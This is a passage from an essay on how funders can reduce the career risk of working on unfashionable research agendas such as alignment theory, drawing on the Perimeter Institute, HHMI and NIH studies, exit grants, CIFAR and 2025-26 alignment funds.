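An older comparison is the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Canada. Mike Lazaridis, a co-founder of the company that made the BlackBerry phone, started it in 1999 and gave it C$100 million of his own money. The Canadian and Ontario governments later became major funders too.

Lee Smolin, who complained about the job market for people outside string theory, was one of the Perimeter Institute's first faculty members and was still there two decades later. Laurent Freidel and Bianca Dittrich, who study approaches to quantum gravity other than string theory, also got faculty posts. So the institute gave some researchers outside the dominant programme lasting careers. But Fotini Markopoulou, another early faculty member with unconventional ideas about quantum gravity, left physics and co-founded a technology company.

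Perimeter also employed string theorists, including Robert Myers, who was there from the beginning and became its director in 2019. This probably helped the dissenters, who had expert critics among their colleagues and an employer that other physicists took seriously. A postdoc from an institute that employed only opponents of string theory might have found it harder to get another job.

But such an institute has few permanent posts, and most of its young researchers leave after a few years. Those working outside string theory had to return to the job market Smolin had described, with a better reference but no guarantee that a department would hire them.

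A large gift can nonetheless support a few people for a very long time. An institute that invests C$100 million and spends 4 per cent of it a year can spend C$4 million annually, enough for 20 researchers at C$200,000 each. On the same assumptions, the $16 million that MIRI held at the end of 2024 would have supported three theorists indefinitely, about as many as now work on the learning-theoretic agenda.

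## How funders can reduce the career cost

A funder who can't endow an institute can still reduce the career risk of working on an unfashionable agenda. Funding can improve researchers' odds of producing recognised results, or limit the damage to their careers if they return to mainstream work without such results.

| Instrument | What the money pays for | Effect on the career cost | How it can fail |
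|---|---|---|---|
| Longer grant | More years on the same work | Better odds, but a longer gap to explain | The researcher returns to the job market later and worse off |
| Funding the person | Freedom to change plans | Better odds | The money goes to people with reputations, who may leave the agenda |
| Exit grant | A return to other work | Smaller loss | It attracts people who expect to fail |
| Teaching relief | Research time for someone with a post | Better odds, with the loss already small | The university fills the time with other duties |
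| Endowed chair | A permanent post | Very small loss | The holder or a successor changes subject |
| Core funding | An institute's costs for several years | A salary through bad years | The institute drops the agenda |
| Prize | Work already done | A reward for success, but no help after failure | Only people who can afford to wait will try |

### Why tolerate early failure

Companies have a similar problem. If an employer pays only for results, employees will stick to familiar methods, because new ones usually fail at first. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out what kind of contract would persuade someone to try a new method anyway.

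In his model, an employee works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. Suppose the familiar method succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The new method has a 40 per cent chance at first, but if it works once, its chance of working again is 80 per cent. An employee who always uses the familiar method averages one success over the two periods. An employee who starts with the new method, and returns to the familiar one only if it fails, averages 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02. The employer should therefore want the employee to try the new method, even though it will probably fail the first time.

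If the employer pays for success in the first period, however, the employee will choose the familiar method. Manso's best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success and rewards later success instead, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who does the reverse. In some cases the employer should even pay for an early failure, because it is better evidence that the employee tried the new method than two successes would be.

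A contract that tolerates early failure can also protect people who don't work hard. Manso's contract deals with this by making the reward for later success large enough that an employee wouldn't want to miss it. The employer also has to commit to both periods in advance, because a series of short contracts costs more and sometimes can't get anyone to try the new method at all.

Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory and found that people whose pay schemes allowed for early failure and rewarded long-term success explored more than others and were more likely to discover a new strategy. In *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), Manso gives tenure and golden parachutes, the payments some executives receive when they lose their jobs, as examples of such protection. An exit grant would give a theorist similar protection on a smaller scale.

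But the employee in Manso's model goes back to the familiar method after one failure, while a holdout carries on after many. Manso's result therefore supports paying someone to seriously try agent foundations more than it supports paying someone to spend a third decade on it. It also assumes that the employer can recognise a success, which funders often can't do when the work is hard to judge.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

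In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. Its reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all his effort on it anyway. By his own account, his funding would have ended abruptly if he had lacked strong results when the grant came up for renewal. He got them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

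Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), but they suspect that few scientists would take such a gamble. They compared NIH grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, to find out whether gentler funding terms lead to bolder research.

The charity funds people rather than projects. It typically appointed investigators for five years and let them change direction freely. At the first review, it cared more about whether they had started uncertain new work than about what they had achieved, and it ended 15.5 per cent of appointments. At the second review, when past achievements did affect the decision, it ended 28 per cent of those remaining. It gave anyone it dropped another two years of funding while they looked for money elsewhere. NIH grants were usually shorter, paid for specified projects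 and were harder to renew after a failure.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on standard grants. They dropped people with no good match in the other group, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators before the appointment.

The study's preferred estimate is that the programme increased the number of papers an investigator published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by about 96 per cent. Investigators also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the same person had published before the appointment. One would expect people taking bigger risks to produce more hits and more flops.

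The two groups published at similar rates for about three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme on its first three years would probably have cancelled it.

The main doubt is about selection, because the charity chose people who already had a major success, and its judges may have been good at spotting scientists about to do something bold. Nintil's critical review, *HHMI and NIH*, calculates from the study's data that the investigators had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 per cent as the comparison group before the award, and 2.65 times as many over their whole careers. The career totals include the earlier papers, so they understate any change after the award. But the pre-award ratio shows how unequal the groups were from the start, and Nintil suspects that the 96 per cent figure is too good to be true.

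Azoulay and colleagues' best evidence that the charity did more than pick the most able scientists is that its investigators also had more flops, which selection for ability alone should not produce. They concede that they can't rule out a subtler kind of selection. They also can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money, because the investigators had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

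The study has another limitation for funders of neglected alignment agendas. After their appointment, investigators' subjects overlapped with their earlier ones about 10 per cent less than the comparison group's did. The programme seems to have encouraged people to move to new topics, whereas a holdout stays with an old one. A funder who gives a theorist complete freedom has to accept that she may leave the agenda.

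### Whether longer grants make researchers bolder

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting between two and ten years, with both figures chosen at random. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list that included riskier projects, faster work and larger versions of existing projects.

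Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Doubling a grant's length raised the share who chose riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among others. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure face other deadlines, such as the tenure decision, that a slightly longer grant doesn't change.

Changing the size or length of a grant by 15 to 30 per cent, about as much as a funder might realistically do, changed professors' chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The professors were answering a hypothetical question, and only about 3 per cent of those Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. But the result makes sense for alignment, because a postdoc given an extra year could still have nothing to show at the end of it.

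A longer grant can increase a junior researcher's career cost. Suppose that extending the grant from three years to six raises her chance of recognised results from 10 to 20 per cent, but the longer gap increases her loss if she returns without them from $200,000 to $250,000. Her expected career cost then rises from $180,000 (90 per cent of $200,000) to $200,000 (80 per cent of $250,000). Long grants therefore suit people with secure posts, and juniors who take them need some other protection.

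The professors also wanted money much more than time. On average they would have given up only about $57,000 of a grant worth nearly $800,000 to make it a year longer. But most of them could expect to find other grants. Myers and Tham found that people with less access to other funding valued time more, and a theorist with two possible funders is an extreme case. A small, long grant would suit her best, but of the more than 220,000 grants that Myers and Tham examined, fewer than 1.5 per cent were worth under $1 million and lasted more than six years.

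Shorter grants leave researchers dependent on renewal decisions. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They used the papers from each grant to measure its risk in four ways, then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest.

| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate, in percentage points |
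|---|---|
| Papers disrupted earlier work | 11.1 |
| Results were extremely good or bad | 9.5 |
| Investigator moved away from earlier work | 6.9 |
| Topic differed from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 |

Only the largest figure relies on the disputed disruption index. The smallest is the most relevant to a holdout, whose topic is unusual by definition. Even that is a fall of almost a tenth in the chance of renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt found larger penalties for inexperienced investigators and in newer areas of research. They think the full penalty is larger, because they could study only projects that had already won a first grant.

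Some penalty for risky projects may be sensible, because they fail more often and funders can't pay for everything. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that this one is too large, since the risky grants that won renewal led to papers that patents cited more often. Patents are a poor guide to the value of alignment theory, so a funder can take the warning about renewals seriously without relying on the estimate.

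Many scientists think funders hold them back. Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research, had an application that took less than half an hour and at first made decisions within 48 hours. When its founders later surveyed the recipients, 78 per cent of respondents said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints (*What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, Andreessen Horowitz, 2021).

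The respondents had just benefited from an unusual funder, which also ran the survey, and we don't know what they would actually do with the freedom. In their more detailed answers, 81 per cent expected to become more ambitious and 62 per cent to work outside their usual field, but only 44 per cent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others thought unlikely. Removing constraints would probably produce more ambitious science, but far fewer holdouts than the 78 per cent figure suggests.

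### Paying people when an agenda fails

An exit grant reduces the loss directly. Suppose a funder promises a postdoc $100,000 if her three years on an agenda end without recognised results. She has a 90 per cent chance of failing, so the promise costs the funder $90,000 on average. The grant cuts her loss on return from $200,000 to $100,000 and her career cost from $180,000 to $90,000.

The funder now pays the other $90,000. Shifting the cost this way can still be worthwhile, because a loss of $200,000 could stop a postdoc from buying a house or having children, but a large funder would hardly notice it. The funder can also plan for the payments, since making the same promise to 20 postdocs would cost it $1.8 million on average and $2 million at most. The field benefits from the research, so it is fair for the field to share the cost.

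An exit grant can also reduce the total loss if it pays for something useful. If a returning theorist's main problem is out-of-date knowledge, as Hill and colleagues' work on changing fields suggests, she could spend the $100,000 on a year learning to run experiments on language models. If this reduced her loss by $150,000 instead of $100,000, her career cost would be $45,000 and the funder's average cost would still be $90,000. Their combined loss would be $135,000 rather than $180,000.

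The money could attract the wrong people. The table shows what the same $100,000 promise is worth to four invented applicants.

| Applicant | Chance of failure | Loss on return | Average payment | Career cost with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 90% | $200,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Exceptional theorist | 50% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Someone almost certain to fail | 99% | $200,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 |
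| Someone with little to lose | 90% | $60,000 | $90,000 | a gain of $36,000 |

The promised payment is worth almost twice as much to someone who is nearly certain to fail as to the exceptional theorist. The applicant with little to lose is a worse problem, because the payment would exceed his loss by $40,000. A funder should therefore keep the payment below what the applicant would lose. It should also judge ability before making the promise, since failure is very weak evidence of low ability when nine in ten good people fail too.

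The funder could remove the incentive to fail by paying the $100,000 at the end whatever happens, so that nobody would gain by hiding a result. This would cost only $10,000 more on average, because the postdoc would probably have received the money anyway. It would also avoid arguments about whether a half-finished theorem counts as a failure. Unsuitable people would still apply.

Researchers also need to believe that the funder will keep its promise. The Long-Term Future Fund's closure shows that a grantmaker may close before a five-year project ends, so the funder should put the money in a separate account at the start. The nearest precedent is the Howard Hughes programme's two further years of support, but its investigators already had university posts. A theorist without a post needs the money sooner. Abram Demski, for example, was still looking for funding more than a month after he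 left MIRI.

### Supporting people who already have posts

A funder can avoid much of this expense by choosing researchers who would lose little on their return. A tenured mathematician doesn't need an exit grant, but she may need time. In the earlier example, she had 15 hours a week for a neglected agenda and spent ten of them keeping up with it. If a funder paid someone else to do ten hours of her teaching and administration each week, she would have 15 hours for making progress instead of five.

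If the replacement costs $40,000 a year, each extra weekly hour of progress costs $4,000. A full-time researcher who costs $200,000 and makes progress for 30 hours a week costs about $6,700 per weekly hour. Teaching relief is good value if the professor spends the freed time on the agenda. Her department may put her on another committee, or she may use the hours for work her colleagues admire. The funder should get the university's agreement in writing and ask her each year how she spent the time.

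An endowed chair goes further by creating a permanent post. At a spending rate of 4 per cent a year, a chair that costs $200,000 annually needs an endowment of $5 million. For someone without tenure, this removes most of the career risk, but the funder gives up nearly all control. Academic freedom allows the professor to abandon the agenda, and when she retires the department can appoint someone more conventional. A chair also funds work decades from now, which may be too late to help. If only the next ten years matter, funding the post for that long costs $2 million.

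The best-known success of supporting researchers who already have posts is in AI. In 2004, when neural networks were unfashionable and papers about them were hard to publish, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation under Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who also had university posts, joined him. Because CIFAR didn't have to pay members' full salaries, it could spend modest sums on bringing them together and helping them train students. Hinton's group later built AlexNet, which brought neural networks into fashion.

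Meetings gave these researchers colleagues who took their work seriously, which tenure couldn't. A similar programme for alignment theory would be cheap. If it cost $500,000 a year and supported 20 professors, it would spend $25,000 on each, an eighth of the cost of a full-time researcher.

But one success is weak evidence. CIFAR's programme is famous because neural networks worked, and programmes that kept failed ideas alive don't become famous. If only one in 20 such programmes succeeded, a funder that ran all 20 for ten years at the same price would spend $100 million per success. That might still be a bargain, but a smaller one than CIFAR's case alone would suggest. Neural networks also needed fast graphics chips and huge collections of labelled images, which came from elsewhere. Hinton had already worked on neural networks through decades of unpopularity, so he might have continued without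 CIFAR.

The comparison between neural networks and alignment also fails on how results are tested. AlexNet beat its rivals in a public competition, and sceptics could see by how much. Agent foundations has no such competition, so its researchers could meet for ten years without anyone finding out whether they were right.

### Institutes and prizes

Core funding doesn't protect an agenda if the institute changes its mind, as MIRI did. A funder could restrict the money to one agenda, let the researchers choose their projects within it, and require the institute to give the team a year's notice before closing it. For five people at $200,000 each, the notice would cost $1 million. The funder would have to accept that the institute might spend that year paying for work it no longer believed in.

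Prizes for past work are attractive because funders pay only for success, but the postdoc can't use a prize to pay her rent while she works. Without an exit grant, she has a 10 per cent chance of success and an average career cost of $180,000, so a prize would have to be worth $1.8 million to make up for that cost on average. Paying her whole $200,000 loss after a failure would cost the funder the same $180,000 on average, and she would take no gamble.

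For a tenured professor, whose career cost in the earlier example was $18,000, a prize of $180,000 would be enough. Prizes therefore suit people who would lose little by failing. They can also help a junior researcher whose success her field hasn't noticed, because a hiring committee that can't read her proofs can still recognise an award. Judges need to be patient, since the most novel papers in Wang and colleagues' study were at a disadvantage within their own fields for seven years.

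The two payments work better together. A modest exit grant lets people without savings try an agenda, and a later prize gives them a reason to work hard on it. This is close to Manso's contract, which pays people even if they fail early and pays them more if they succeed later.

### What alignment funders offered in 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* (2025) offered up to £1 million per project, sometimes more, and named learning theory and information theory among the fields that could contribute. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, £1 million would support one for more than six years, or three for just over two.

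The process was quick for a government. According to AISI's *How to apply* (2025), applicants sent an expression of interest by 10 September and heard back a week later. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their full applications with a research sponsor, and the institute aimed to decide within five weeks of receiving them.

The fund began with more than £15 million (CIFAR, 2025). Canada's AI safety institute contributed up to $1 million through CIFAR for Canadian research. Amazon's cloud business also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, though these are much less useful to someone who proves theorems. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). It made its first awards that month, to 60 projects in eight countries.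 Even if the entire £27 million had gone to these projects, the average award would have been £450,000.

The government expected to open a second round in the summer. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. A mathematician who took up alignment in the first round can't plan on a second grant from the same source, however good her work is.

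In early 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, expecting to spend about $40 million on anything from computing credits to new organisations. Most of the areas were experimental, but theorists could apply under a few, including the study of why training favours some solutions over others. Research projects were to last between six months and two years, which is short for work like Vanessa Kosoy's. Coefficient Giving also gives core funding, at least to institutes that combine theory with experiment. It granted Timaeus $1.6 million for operating expenses and Resolution much more.

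The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. It supports organisations rather than individuals, so an independent theorist needs a charity to receive the money for her. Several people assess each application separately, and one strong supporter can be enough to secure a grant. This helps unusual agendas, but an applicant has to win that support again to get another grant in a later round.

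All three have paid for research on neglected agendas, but they mostly fund time to work, and a junior researcher needs protection when that time runs out. Coefficient Giving's career development grants come closest to providing this, because someone who had given up on an agenda could ask for money to retrain. However, she would have to apply after she had failed, so she can't count on the money when deciding whether to start. Naming theory in a call for proposals also helps less than setting money aside for it, because theorists still have to compete with work that is easier to evaluate.

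### Telling persistence from stagnation

Funders who make long grants have to decide when to stop. Nintil compares this to the halting problem in computer science, which is to determine whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. No general method can do this for every program, and funders similarly lack a general method for deciding when to stop supporting a researcher. In practice, nearly all of them pay for a fixed period and then review the work.

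Nintil describes a mathematical model in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to start many projects and quickly stop those that show no promise. The model treats the list of projects as fixed, but Nintil objects that scientists decide what to propose by guessing what funders will tolerate, so if funders stop projects early, nobody will propose slow ones. This seems right, and it applies strongly to alignment theory, where a funder of holdouts wants to see slow projects.

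A lack of results is weaker evidence against a slow agenda than against a fast one, so a funder can ask how likely results would be by now if the agenda were sound. Suppose, as in the earlier example of an institute, that an agenda has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and that a sound agenda gives a researcher results within three years half the time. After three years without results, the chance that it is sound falls to 11 per cent, and after six years to 6 per cent. If a sound agenda would produce results within three years nine times in ten, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent after three years without any.

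A researcher should write down at the start how long she expects each step to take and what result would make her give up. Her time estimates will often be wrong, but with a written record she can't decide after six years that she had always planned on ten.

The first review can then look at how her attempts have failed. A theorist who is making progress can usually show that her latest definition failed for a different reason from the one before, or that one counterexample rules out a whole family of approaches. She may also be able to teach a newcomer in a week what took her a year to discover. If she is stuck, she may be restating the same open problem in new vocabulary, or adding assumptions to save a theorem until it no longer describes any AI system people might build.

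The Howard Hughes programme's reviews are a useful model for funders. Investigators submitted only their five best papers and a short plan, then defended them in person before eminent scientists from outside the programme. A theorist could submit five pieces of work of any kind, including an explanation of her most instructive failure. The panel should include someone who knows the agenda, a mathematician with no stake in it, and a critic paid to spend long enough on the work to find its faults. Hiring the critic for ten days at $1,000 a day would cost $10,000, less than 2 per cent of a three-year grant at $200,000 a year.

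The second review should be stricter, as it was for the Howard Hughes investigators. By then the theorist has had time to reach some of the steps she named. If the funder still can't find anyone outside her circle to vouch for any of them, it should probably stop funding her.

The researcher will often know before the panel does that her agenda isn't working. If admitting it would cost her $200,000, she has a strong reason to ask for another year, and perhaps to convince herself that she needs one. An exit grant of $100,000 would halve that loss.
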